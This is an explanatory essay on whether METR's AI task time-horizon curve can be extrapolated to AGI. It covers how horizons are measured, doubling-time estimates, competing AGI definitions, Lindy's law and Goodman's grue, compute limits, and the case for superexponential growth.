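# Extrapolating AI progress curves to AGI: what the trends justify and who bears the burden of proof

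## How a progress curve becomes an argument for AGI

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI that can do nearly all the cognitive work that people can do. Nobody knows when or whether it will arrive. People who think it is near often point to a capability curve, a chart that plots some measure of AI performance against the models' release dates. The points rise over time, and the reader extends the trend into the future.

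The best-known capability curve plots the length of the tasks that AI agents can complete. METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley, California, that tests what AI systems can do, first published it in March 2025. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, the statisticians Nguyen and Fithian (2026) argue that METR could estimate its numbers better. Even so, they credit the curve with helping to set off calls for a slowdown in AI development, including from the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and US Senator Bernie Sanders.

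### Why ordinary test scores run out

The obvious thing to plot is a benchmark score. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, and the score is usually the percentage of tasks a model gets right, so it can't rise past 100. Once the leading models all score in the high nineties, the benchmark is saturated. The remaining differences in score may reflect mistakes in the answer key as much as differences between the models.

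The way people build benchmarks further shortens the time they stay useful. HellaSwag and Humanity's Last Exam, for example, kept problems that the best models of the day got wrong. Models score near the floor on such a test at first, and a few years later they may score too close to the maximum for the test to distinguish between them. GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, would score roughly zero on a test hard enough to challenge Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in early 2025. Plotting many benchmarks together therefore produces a row of short S-shaped curves, each in its own unit, with no single line to extend.

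Epoch AI, another research group, deals with this by statistically combining many benchmarks into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The index can cover a wide range, but as Nguyen and Fithian point out, its points have no meaning outside the index. METR instead measured tasks by how long they take a person.

### From timed tasks to a trend line

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), the METR paper behind the chart, starts by measuring how long tasks take people. Its 170 tasks are mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. One of the shortest, a multiple-choice question about which of four files is a shell script, takes three seconds. Looking up a simple fact on Wikipedia takes a minute. Fixing a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation takes nine minutes, writing a script to convert data from one format to another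 takes 56 minutes, and speeding up a trading simulator with custom graphics-chip code takes eight hours.

The people were professionals with about five years' experience on average. On the main set of tasks, they worked in the same software environment as the AI agents, and METR paid them bonuses for succeeding and for beating other people's times. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, which limits the effect of one very slow attempt. METR's researchers had to estimate the lengths of 21 tasks themselves, which is one of several weaknesses in these human baselines.

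Each model then attempted the same tasks, about eight times per task. A language model on its own only produces text, so METR ran each one inside a scaffold, a program that lets the model issue commands and read the results. An automatic scorer graded every run, and METR converted the grades to pass or fail. The pass mark is roughly what a competent person achieves, so a model that completes most of a hard task but falls short of that mark receives no credit.

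Models succeed less often on tasks that take people longer, and the decline is fairly smooth when task length is on a logarithmic scale. For each model METR fits a logistic curve to it:

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + \exp\big(b(\log_2 t - \log_2 h)\big)}$$

Here $p$ is the probability that the model completes a task, $t$ is the time the task takes a person, $b$ sets how sharply success drops as tasks get longer, and $h$ is the model's 50% time horizon. When $t = h$, the exponent is zero and $p$ is one half.

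An invented model with $h = 300$ minutes and $b = 0.7$ succeeds on half of five-hour tasks. A ten-hour task is one doubling longer, so $p = 1/(1 + e^{0.7})$, or about 33%. At the 80% horizon, $p = 0.8$, so the exponential must equal 0.25 and $\log_2 t - \log_2 h = \ln(0.25)/0.7$, or about −1.98. That is nearly two halvings of 300 minutes, which gives $t$ of about 76 minutes. The same curve gives a 99% horizon of about three minutes, though METR does not publish 99% horizons because measuring them would take many more very short tasks than it has.

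The last step is to plot each model's horizon, on a logarithmic scale, against its release date and fit a straight line. GPT-2's horizon is about two seconds and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's is 59 minutes. Over the six years between their releases, the horizon doubled about every 212 days, or seven months, with a 95% confidence interval of 171 to 249 days. The 80% horizons were much shorter (15 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet) but doubled at almost the same pace. METR estimates the horizons without using release dates, so the exponential trend is an empirical finding rather than a product of the method.

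The estimate of any one model's time horizon is imprecise. The slope of the trend is more reliable because all the models face the same tasks. If the set happens to include easy tasks, all the horizons come out too long together, which raises the line without changing its slope. If every horizon were too long by a factor of ten, or 3.3 doublings, correcting the error would delay any date read off the line by about two years. An error in the slope matters far more because its effect grows with every year of extrapolation.

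Kwa and colleagues extrapolated the trend to a horizon of one working month, which they count as 167 hours. Reaching that from 59 minutes requires an increase by a factor of about 170, or 7.4 doublings, which would take a little over four years, until mid-2029. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), a revision of the paper with newer models and a doubling time of 207 days, Kwa, West and colleagues give the same central date and an 80% interval about two years wide. They add that the interval leaves out most of their uncertainty, which is about whether the trend will change and whether the tasks resemble real work.

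Human time has no upper limit, but a set of tasks does, and METR's set has since become too easy to measure the strongest models reliably, as happened with other benchmarks. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, reported in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026), was about 12 hours, with a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Since May 2026, METR's running results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, has carried a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. The update in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) added much longer and more open-ended tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models remain weaker at work that calls for judgment than at coding.

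### What a five-hour horizon means

An AI's five-hour horizon refers to how long a task would take a person, which indicates how hard the task is. The most common misreading is that the AI works by itself for five hours. METR reports that agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. A thousand one-hour maths problems still count as a one-hour task, because a thousand people (or a thousand copies of a model) could share them out. A long task in METR's sense is more like debugging a complicated system, where each repair exposes a problem that makes sense only to someone who remembers the earlier ones.

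An AI with a five-hour horizon also can't do every five-hour job, partly because the 50% success rate is an average over very uneven results. OpenAI's GPT-5 had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

The tasks are also more clearly defined than most work. They come with complete instructions and a clear test of success, and the people METR timed had no prior context, like a freelancer new to a project. On some repairs to METR's own software, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintain it. A model's horizon would look much shorter if METR based task lengths on the maintainers' times. The headline figure applies to software and related fields. Across all economically valuable tasks,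 METR expects horizons to vary by several orders of magnitude.

### Where the finishing line is

To extrapolate from this curve to AGI, someone has to specify which point on it counts as AGI. That point differs quite a lot between the definitions in use.

The AI researcher Richard Ngo proposed in 2023 that AGI be defined relative to a length of time. A "one-month AGI" outperforms most knowledgeable people who have a month of working hours for the task, including at writing large applications, founding companies and making scientific discoveries. This is partly why METR's extrapolation stops at 167 hours, about one working month. Ngo's definition is the easiest to mark on the chart, but the fit is rough, because he requires beating most experts on tasks in general, while METR measures whether a system finishes software and research tasks half the time. Kwa and colleagues say they are forecasting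 a one-month horizon on software, not one-month AGI.

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, October 2025) defines AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It adapts the test batteries that psychologists use on people to score AI systems in ten equally weighted areas of cognition, with a total of 100% counting as AGI. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%, with an especially severe weakness in storing long-term memories. GPT-5 was 43 points short of AGI by this definition and, going by its METR horizon, about six doublings short of a working month. Neither distance can be converted into the other, because a model's software horizon could double several times without any improvement in its long-term memory.

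Under a stricter definition, an AGI can do whatever people can do, however long it takes them. There may then be no task length at which its success rate falls to one half, and Kwa and colleagues note that its horizon could technically be infinite. A steady exponential never reaches an infinite horizon, though it eventually passes every finite one. Anyone who holds this definition therefore has to expect the growth rate to rise without limit or name a finite horizon that is good enough.

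The standard for machine intelligence also changes. Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence* recalls that GPT-4.5 passed the Turing test in 2025, holding a conversation well enough to be taken for a person, and that this barely made the news. Sceptics may have raised the standard once a model met it, but it's also possible that the test was never a good proxy for what people cared about. METR's chart could turn out to be a poor proxy too.

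### Four premises

With a curve and a finishing line in hand, the argument runs as follows:

1. The measure tracks an ability that matters for AGI.
2. Its past trend has a known shape, such as a constant doubling time.
3. The trend will last until the measure reaches some level.
4. An AI at that level is AGI, or leads to it.

Many forecasts that appear to be about AGI use only the middle two. In January 2026 Cotra, who now works at METR, started from a horizon of about five hours and a doubling time of a little over six months. That gives somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year, which Cotra raised to 24 because recent doublings had looked faster. This is a prediction about METR's measure and requires no opinion on AGI.

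The points on the chart are direct evidence for only one of the premises, the shape of the past trend, and that evidence is fairly good. METR found that an exponential fitted the data for models up to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reran the analysis to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variant, but a systematic error in those human times could shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 either way. When METR (2026) released a larger task set in January, it also called the trend somewhat sensitive to the choice of tasks.

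Nguyen and Fithian point out that tasks people finish in two minutes are almost as hard for AI models as tasks people finish in 30. Going from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore a much smaller achievement than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold gains. They do not dispute that the trend is exponential, but a constant doubling time in human minutes need not mean constant progress in anything else. Most people who reject the constant doubling time outright think it understates progress. They believe the doubling time is shrinking, so any given level will come sooner than the straight line implies.

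Some people expect the curve to bend. The existing data cannot rule this out, because the early part of an S-shaped curve looks like an exponential. METR sees no sign of a slowdown, but warns that with only the early part to go on, small changes in the data would greatly change the estimated ceiling. Others think a trend this long should be expected to continue unless someone can say what will stop it, so the disagreement is partly about who bears the burden of proof.

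A different group of critics says the curve measures the wrong thing. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons extrapolated from METR's chart with figures OpenAI and Google have published about work inside their own companies. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. A gap of that size need not defeat the argument. Thirty-three is about five doublings, so if horizons for real work followed the same trend, they would lag by about three years at the original pace. A widening gap would be much more serious, since it would mean that horizons for real work are growing more slowly. Naam reports that the gap did widen, at least in OpenAI's figures from June to October 2026.

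The argument still has to get from a level on the chart to AGI. People who think today's AI lacks some necessary ingredient can accept a one-month software horizon and deny that it amounts to AGI, or they can doubt that the trend will get that far without the ingredient. The usual reply is that such an AI could still lead to AGI, because an AI that is very good at software and machine learning could speed up AI research, and the faster research could supply whatever is missing. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, gives an extreme version of this argument, in which naive extrapolation gives superintelligence, AI well beyond human ability, within a year if the acceleration compounds. In this version, a fairly low point on the curve could be enough, and the narrowness of METR's tasks matters less because software and machine learning make up much or all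 of AI research. But the compounding is an extra assumption that a plot of horizons against release dates cannot establish.

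## The view that the trend will continue unless there is reason to think otherwise

Forecasters who expect the trend to last take the past rate of progress as the default and depart from it only when someone gives a specific reason, such as a coming shortage of chips. They don't usually claim to know exactly why the trend has lasted so far.

Joel Becker's *Straight lines on graphs* describes how people come to expect AI trends to continue. Becker, who works at METR, writes that most people start out suspicious of the idea that AI progress is regular as well as fast, including those who now believe it. He says debate rarely changes their minds, but over time they notice that extending a straight line would have predicted AI's abilities better than their own guesses did.

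This is thin evidence, partly because people whose guesses were more accurate than the line had less reason to end up working on METR's chart. Becker calls the essay mostly illustrative. But Becker is right to compare the line with people's guesses, because in practice the alternative to extending the line is often just a feeling that progress can't go on like this. A crude rule can be wrong fairly often and still be more accurate than that feeling.

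### Different levels, similar slopes

One objection to a chart of software tasks is that AI is much worse at other things. Becker responds by separating the level of an ability (how good AI is at it today) from its slope (how fast AI is getting better at it). The levels differ enormously. Becker assumes the slopes are about the same, with a doubling every three to seven months for writing quality and research taste as well as for programming, but he treats this as a starting assumption and doesn't think it is literally true.

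Some evidence supports it. When METR estimated time horizons in other domains, it found similar exponential trends, though the horizons differed in length. Models were far worse at operating a computer by looking at the screen than at programming, for example, but Becker found the rates of improvement strikingly similar.

If the slopes are equal, AI will reach the same level in its weaker skills, only later. If a skill's horizon is 100 times shorter than the software horizon, it is 6.6 doublings behind. It would reach today's software level in about 20 months with a three-month doubling time, or just under four years with a seven-month one. Someone who accepts that AI's abilities are very uneven can therefore still use a narrow chart to forecast general ability, provided the slopes stay equal.

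Becker gives a reason to doubt that benchmark tasks are representative. Companies increasingly train models by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks and training reinforces whatever worked. This is easiest with tasks that a computer can check easily, and benchmark designers want the same kind of task. The tests may therefore have come to resemble the training, in which case a more representative set of tasks would show slower progress.

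Becker also describes a scenario in which the slopes differ. In this scenario, pre-training, the initial training on huge amounts of text, improves performance in every field, with a doubling time of perhaps six months. Companies then add further progress in fields they choose, so far mainly software and AI research. If software horizons double every 3.6 months and other horizons every six, the ratio between them doubles every nine months. The widening gap that Naam found in OpenAI's figures fits this scenario better than equal slopes, though the figures cover only a few months at one company.

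### Reading a date off the line

If the doubling time is constant, the forecast is a single multiplication:

$$\text{time to threshold} = \text{doubling time} \times \log_2\left(\frac{\text{target horizon}}{\text{current horizon}}\right)$$

Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, reports the current figures from METR's November update. Recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. If a working week is 40 hours and the target is a working year of 2,000 hours, the target is 50 times the current length, or 5.6 doublings away. At 3.6 months per doubling, models would reach it in about 20 months, in the summer of 2028. At the seven months per doubling that METR originally found for 2019 to 2025, they would reach it in about 40 months, in early 2030.

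| Target horizon | Doublings from 40 hours | Months at a 3.6-month doubling time | Months at a 7-month doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 167 hours (a working month) | 2.1 | 7 | 14 |
| 1,000 hours | 4.6 | 17 | 33 |
| 2,000 hours (a working year) | 5.6 | 20 | 40 |
| 4,000 hours | 6.6 | 24 | 47 |

Doubling the target adds only one doubling time to the forecast, whereas changing the doubling time lengthens or shortens the whole wait in proportion. If the doubling time is seven months instead of 3.6, the working-year horizon arrives about 19 months later. To get the same delay at the faster pace, a forecaster would have to raise the target from one working year to about 40, a whole career. Two people who agree on the faster pace but disagree about whether AGI requires a one-month or a one-year horizon will have forecasts only about 13 months apart.

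Errors in the current horizon shift the date even less at the faster pace. The 2.3-fold systematic error that ErnestScribbler considered would shift it by a little over four months. Accounting for people's failed attempts at the tasks, which METR leaves out, would raise the horizons by 28% to 47% and bring the date forward by at most two months.

ErnestScribbler also found a possible source of error in the doubling time, which the public data can't rule out. METR may have given its harder tasks to stronger people. They would have finished those tasks faster than the people who did the easy ones would have, so the long tasks would look shorter than they should. The horizons of recent models would then be too low, and the true doubling time would be shorter than the measured one. Human times are also scarcest for long tasks. METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or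 more in the task set it released in January 2026, and relied on estimates for the rest.

The formula also treats every doubling as equally hard. Nguyen and Fithian found that this is nearly true outside the flat stretch between two and 30 minutes, with difficulty for AI rising almost in proportion to the logarithm of task length. This is mildly reassuring for a forecast that starts at 40 hours, but a 2,000-hour task is far longer than nearly all the tasks in their data.

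### Lindy's law

These dates assume the doubling time stays the same for 20 or 40 months. Scott Alexander's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* (2026) offers a way to put a probability on that without knowing anything about AI. Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, agrees that every exponential eventually flattens into a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve, but objects to assuming that it will flatten just when someone is analysing it. Forecasters have made this mistake with solar power and birth rates.

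Alexander writes that the best way to predict when the curve will bend is to understand the process behind it, as an epidemiologist can with an infection. For anyone who doesn't understand the process, he recommends Lindy's law, the rule of thumb that something of unknown lifespan will last about as long again as it already has.

Alexander gives the example of a geyser with a sign showing the time since it last erupted. If the sign shows 100,000 years, an eruption in the next hour is very unlikely, because the visitor would have to have arrived at the very end of a very long cycle. An eruption within the hour is quite likely if the sign shows ten minutes. In both cases, the median forecast for the remaining wait is the time on the sign.

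The astrophysicist Richard Gott published the same reasoning in 1993, in *Implications of the Copernican principle for our future prospects*. The Copernican principle is the assumption that an observer's position is nothing special, and Gott applied it to time. Suppose that something lasts $T$ years in total and that someone comes across it at a random moment, when it is $t$ years old. The fraction of its life that has passed, $t/T$, is then equally likely to be anything between zero and one. For the thing to last more than $s$ further years, $T$ must exceed $t + s$, which means that the fraction must be below $t/(t+s)$. The chance that a number picked evenly between zero and one falls below some value is that value itself, so

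$$P(\text{lasts more than } s \text{ further years}) = \frac{t}{t+s}$$

Gott's best-known example was the Berlin Wall, which he visited in 1969, when it was eight years old. There was a 50% chance that he was seeing it in the middle half of its life. If so, it would last for another third to three times its current age, or roughly three to 24 more years. It fell 20 years after his visit, within that range.

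Alexander dates the current era of AI progress from 2019, so the trend was seven years old when he wrote. Its chance of lasting two more years is 7/9, which leaves a 22% chance that it ends sooner. The chance of lasting $s$ more years falls to one half when $s$ equals the trend's age $t$, so the median forecast is that it lasts another seven years.

Alexander also says that the trend should continue for another seven years "on average", but seven years can't be the mean. The mean is the area under the curve $t/(t+s)$, which falls so slowly that the area is infinite. If the remaining life is capped at 70 years, the mean is about 17 years. With a cap of 700 years, it is about 32, and it keeps rising as the cap rises. A small chance of an extremely long run makes the mean useless here, while the median stays at seven years.

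The result depends heavily on when the trend is taken to have started. Alexander's rule for a mysterious trend is that the expected time until it next changes shape equals the time since it last did. *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress* points out that METR's trend appears to have changed in 2024, when the doubling time dropped from around seven months to around 3.5. If it did, the current pace was only about two and a half years old in late 2026. It would then have a 44% chance of ending within two years and about a 60% chance of lasting the 20 months needed to reach a working-year horizon. A seven-year-old trend would have about an 80% chance of lasting 20 months.

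Becker is sceptical that reinforcement learning caused a general change of pace in 2024, partly because about 20 useful data points can't reliably separate a real break from luck. Someone who thinks there was no break can date the trend from 2019, but then has less reason to use the short doubling time. At seven months per doubling, the trend has to last another 40 months, and the chance that a seven-year-old trend does so is 68%. A forecaster who combines the recent trend's pace with the long trend's age gets a higher probability than either reading supports.

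These are also chances that the trend changes in either direction. A speed-up would end the trend too, and would bring the date forward.

### Always at the halfway point

An observer who uses Lindy's law will always estimate that they are at the halfway point. Someone who applied it to a play every evening would still estimate on closing night that the run was half over.

A median forecast should behave this way, though. If a play runs for 100 nights, the forecast that it will last at least as long again is right for the first half of the run and wrong for the second. Gott's 50% range is right from about night 25 to night 75. The odds are correct for someone who turns up on a random night, but not for a critic who only attends opening nights. Gott warned against using the formula at a wedding to predict how long the marriage will last, because a wedding guest hasn't arrived at a random moment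 in the marriage.

People probably don't look at AI progress at a random moment either. Most look because METR's chart is famous, and it became famous after the trend had held for years. A chart that bent early would have attracted much less attention. The trend could therefore have lasted this long partly by luck, in which case the formula would overestimate how much longer it will continue.

The formula also uses only age. A driver who has gone 100 metres and can see a wall ten metres ahead shouldn't expect to go another 100. Alexander would agree, since he recommends Lindy's law only to people who treat AI as a black box and asks anyone who claims to know more to produce a model. So the seven-year median is a starting point that should be revised in light of good information about chips or money.

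### Many curves through the same points

The past data can't determine which line to extend. In *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955), the philosopher Nelson Goodman showed that this problem affects all reasoning from past to future. He invented the word "grue", which applies to things examined before some date if they are green and to all other things if they are blue. Every emerald examined before that date is both green and grue. The evidence therefore fits "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well, but the second rule implies that any emerald not examined before that date is blue.

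In the same way, "the horizon doubles every 3.6 months" and "the horizon doubles every 3.6 months until the end of 2027 and then stops" fit every point on METR's recent trend equally well. Goodman anticipated the objection that a rule like the second is more complicated because it includes an arbitrary date. He defined a partner word for "grue", "bleen", with the colours swapped, and showed that someone who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" as basic words would need a date to define "green", so a rule's simplicity depends partly on the language in which people state it.

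Goodman's own solution was to prefer terms that people have often used in successful predictions, which he called entrenched. This counts against growth that stops at the end of 2027 for no reason, because nobody has a record of successful predictions using that pattern. But exponential and S-shaped curves, the two that people argue about, both have long records, so entrenchment doesn't decide between them.

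Whether METR's line is straight depends on the choice of units. The same models' results would form a different curve if plotted on Nguyen and Fithian's scale of difficulty for AI. Someone who predicts that the straight line will continue has therefore already chosen the units in which to expect a straight line.

METR's data can't locate the ceiling of an S-curve, which is a good reason not to publish an estimate of it but isn't evidence that there's no ceiling. Lindy's law handles the problem more directly by spreading probability over all possible stopping dates. For a seven-year-old trend, it gives a one-in-eight chance of a stop in the coming year and a smaller chance for each later year. A forecaster has to know something about what produces the trend to do better than this.

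### What produces the line

The physicist David Deutsch argued in a 2009 TED talk, *A new way to explain explanation*, that a prediction that a trend will continue is no better than "a wizard did it" unless it comes with an account of the cause that is hard to vary. An account is hard to vary if changing its details would stop it from explaining the facts. Critics of AI extrapolation use this argument against METR's chart and similar charts of AI companies' revenue. Someone who extended Spain's growth before the 2008 financial crisis through the following decade would have been badly wrong, and could not have known it from the growth figures alone.

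Defenders of this view reply that causal stories have problems too. Forecasters can see the limits of today's methods but not the methods that nobody has invented yet, so they tend to overestimate the obstacles. Many people expected AI to stall when companies ran out of text to train on. Companies then turned to reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, where a model's own successful attempts become new training data. On this view, money and talent keep moving to whatever works, and the overall trend is more dependable than any explanation of its parts. This argument can justify giving the trend some weight, but it doesn't show that the next method will always arrive in time, and a series of S-curves could include long flat stretches.

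Other defenders of the trend accept Deutsch's demand and point to the inputs. In the deep learning era up to early 2025, developers increased the computation used to train leading models more than fourfold each year. Better algorithms reduced the computation needed for a given level of performance roughly threefold each year. Together, these increased effective compute, meaning computation adjusted for better algorithms, about twelvefold each year. Companies have also had models think for longer on each problem and given them tools for carrying out long tasks.

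On this explanation, the trend should slow when growth in its inputs slows. According to estimates from early 2025, the inputs would grow at their usual rate until about 2028 and then run into limits on money, electricity, chips and researchers by about 2032. Another tenfold increase in AI chips after 2028, for example, might have needed about 40% of US electricity. If the horizon doubles every 3.6 months, it reaches a working year in the summer of 2028, around the start of that period. If it doubles every seven months, it gets there in early 2030, when growth in the inputs may already have slowed. A longer doubling time therefore makes it more likely that the trend will weaken before the horizon reaches a working year.

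Becker, Parker Whitfill and Ben Snodin have a model in which all progress in algorithms ultimately depends on compute, because researchers need it to run experiments. In this model, a slowdown in compute growth can delay milestones substantially. Becker allows that the assumption may be too strong, and he is now inclined to think that AI will reach remarkable milestones before a slowdown has time to matter.

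None of this explains why the horizon, in particular, should grow exponentially. One proposed explanation builds on the philosopher Toby Ord's observation that METR's results roughly fit a model in which an AI has a constant chance of failing at each step of a task. If that chance is $P$, the probability of completing $n$ steps is $(1-P)^n$, which falls to one half when $n$ is about $0.69/P$. An AI with a 2% failure rate has a 50% chance of completing a task of about 34 steps, and one with a 1% rate has the same chance at about 69. Halving the failure rate therefore doubles the horizon, and an exponential trend in horizons means that the failure rate is halving at regular intervals.

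The failure rate could reflect bad luck at each step, or the share of steps that the model doesn't know how to do. On most tasks near its horizon, GPT-5 either succeeds at every attempt or fails at every attempt, which suggests that missing knowledge is the problem on many of them. If so, training on data about similar steps could plausibly fix it. In machine learning, error rates often fall by a fixed proportion each time the amount of data doubles. Exponentially growing data would then make failure rates fall exponentially, which would produce the straight line on METR's chart.

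The same approach has worked for computer chips. Moore's law, that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, is only a trend over time. Wright's law, that costs fall by a similar proportion each time cumulative production doubles, explains much the same progress by the amount manufacturers have produced, so it still gives a forecast if production slows. Deutsch might not be satisfied, because nobody fully understands why the regularity in machine learning holds. The model also leaves out the gains AIs make by thinking for longer, but it does make a prediction that could prove wrong.

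Suppose the failure rate is inversely proportional to the amount of data. The horizon then doubles every 3.6 months if data grows tenfold each year, and every six months if data grows only fourfold. If data grows by 50% each year, roughly the long-run pace of improvement in chips, the horizon doubles every 20 months and takes almost ten years to grow from a working week to a working year. The METR results that Faisal reports showed no sign of such a slowdown as of November 2026.

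## The view that progress is speeding up

If the doubling time stayed at 3.6 months, AI models would reach a time horizon of one working year in the summer of 2028. Some forecasters expect this sooner because the doubling time has already fallen once and may keep falling. Growth with a shrinking doubling time is superexponential and would curve upward on METR's logarithmic chart.

### How the measured doubling time has changed

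According to *METR Time Horizons*, a post from early 2026, METR's original report noted that the doubling time might have shortened from seven months to between three and five in 2024, but only six data points supported this. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put the doubling time at about 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025, compared with 210 days historically. Greenblatt had seen fairly good arguments for a much bigger jump, perhaps to an eight-hour horizon by August 2025, but GPT-5's horizon was a little over two hours.

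In January 2026, METR enlarged its task set from 170 to 228 tasks and estimated the trend again. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives these doubling times:

| Models released since | Original tasks | Enlarged task set |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
| 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

The periods overlap, so the 2019 figures include the faster recent years. METR didn't retest the oldest models and used their old horizons in both columns.

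The two columns cover mostly the same models, so the difference between them comes mainly from the tasks. The enlarged task set lowered the horizons of two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%, which made the line from GPT-4 to GPT-5 steeper. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty. The choice of tasks alone can therefore shorten the doubling time since 2023 by about a month.

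Faisal reported a doubling time of 3.6 months, or about 110 days, from METR's November 2026 update. That is longer than the 89 days METR found in January for models since 2024, but the tasks changed again between the two estimates, so the difference isn't evidence of a slowdown. Still, METR's figures look more like a single change of pace around 2024 than a doubling time that keeps falling.

If a trend line bends only once, it is straight afterward, and a forecaster can extend the steeper part. *Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons* did this in 2025 with a four-month doubling time and got a one-month horizon by the end of 2027, though the post itself called the extrapolation irresponsible. Superexponential growth is a stronger claim because it requires the doubling time to keep shrinking.

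### What happened in 2024

The usual explanation is that companies began to train models with much more reinforcement learning. At first it used a small share of their compute, so they could expand it quickly. Suppose a company trains a model with 100 units of compute and uses 1 of them for reinforcement learning. Increasing reinforcement learning tenfold raises the total to 109 units, but another tenfold increase raises it to 199. From then on, reinforcement learning can't grow much faster than total training compute.

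For this reason, *METR Time Horizons* predicted that growth would slow in 2026 and return to a seven-month doubling time in 2027. Even then, two years of doubling every 3.5 months instead of every seven would make horizons about ten times as long as they would otherwise have been, a lasting head start of about two years. METR's November figure does not yet show a return to the old pace, but the prediction covers another year.

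Progress also sped up on other measures. The Epoch Capabilities Index began to rise about twice as fast in early 2024. Epoch AI looked for acceleration in four metrics and found it in three, apparently because of reasoning models, which developers train with reinforcement learning to work through a problem before answering. The exception was WeirdML V2, a benchmark of unusual machine-learning problems that models attempt without external tools. This may be because developers haven't focused on that kind of work, but Epoch AI also had only about a year of earlier data, too little to detect a change reliably. The three metrics that accelerated mostly cover programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers, so Epoch AI warns that progress may not have sped up in other areas.

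Part of the speed-up on METR's chart may have occurred because tasks get barely harder between two and 30 minutes in length, as Nguyen and Fithian found, and the best models crossed most of that range in 2024. On METR's enlarged task set, GPT-4o, released in May 2024, had a horizon of about five minutes. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released nine months later, had a horizon of about an hour, or less than three months per doubling. Over the next nine months, the horizon rose to five hours and 20 minutes with Claude Opus 4.5, or about 3.7 months per doubling. The small differences in difficulty could explain why progress was so fast in 2024, but it stayed well above the old pace after models had passed the 30-minute mark. All these horizons are uncertain, and the interval for Opus 4.5 runs from just under three hours to about twelve.

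Thomas Kwa, one of the original paper's main authors, raised further doubts in a January note on the method's limitations (METR 2026). METR mostly builds tasks that models can't do yet but might manage in a year or two, so its tasks may favour skills that are about to improve. Kwa also shares Becker's worry that the tests resemble the models' training, since developers can train models on anything a computer can grade. Because METR has estimated rather than measured most of the longest human completion times, a consistent error in those estimates could distort the measured acceleration in 2025.

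*How to game the METR plot* goes further and argues that the method produces the straight line almost automatically. Developers train for the kinds of tasks METR measures, METR mostly adds models that it expects to beat the previous best, and the logistic curve turns each extra success into a longer horizon. This may help explain why the line is so smooth. The slope depends on how quickly models solve more of the tasks, so the argument explains the change of slope only if developers also began to train much harder for such tasks in 2024. That is roughly the reinforcement-learning explanation, and people who accept it can still disagree about how far the gains extend beyond tasks that resemble the training.

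Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that no measure of AI capability has equal steps, unlike the Celsius scale for temperature. This is a serious problem for the claim that a curve is steepening smoothly, because a different scale could straighten the curve. It matters less when a sudden change appears in several measures at about the same date.

### Doubling times that keep shrinking

Suppose the next doubling takes 3.6 months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before. The doublings then take 3.6 months, 3.24 months, 2.92 months and so on, and infinitely many of them fit into a finite time:

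$$3.6 + 3.6(0.9) + 3.6(0.9)^2 + \dots = \frac{3.6}{1 - 0.9} = 36 \text{ months}$$

Starting from a 40-hour horizon in November 2026, models would reach a horizon of one working year in about 16 months, instead of 20 at a steady pace. They would reach 80,000 hours, roughly a whole career, about 25 months after the start. The horizon would become infinite 11 months later, in November 2029.

This date depends almost entirely on the assumed 10%, so it isn't a forecast. If each doubling takes 5% less time than the last, the total is 72 months and the date moves to November 2032. At 15%, the total is 24 months and the date moves to November 2028. If the doubling time stays the same or lengthens at a steady rate, the horizon never becomes infinite. The formula must also fail at some point, because at 10%, after about 45 doublings, the next one would take less than a day.

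Current data are too imprecise to distinguish these cases. Three doublings take 10.8 months at a steady pace and 9.8 months if each takes 10% less time than the one before, a difference of one month. METR's error bars for a single model have usually been about a factor of two in each direction, which is one doubling, or 3.6 months of progress at the steady pace.

Kwa's note for METR describes the same weakness in a forecasting model from the AI Futures Project, a research group best known for the scenario *AI 2027*. One parameter sets how much harder each doubling is than the last. Changing it can move the predicted arrival of an "Automated Coder", an AI that could take over a company's programming, from 2028 to 2050.

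### The unlimited-horizon argument

One reason to expect doubling times to shrink is that AGI, strictly defined, would have an infinite time horizon. A steady exponential never reaches infinity, so if AGI arrives at all, doubling times must shrink first. Kwa calls this a good argument but adds that there is little data on how quickly they would shrink.

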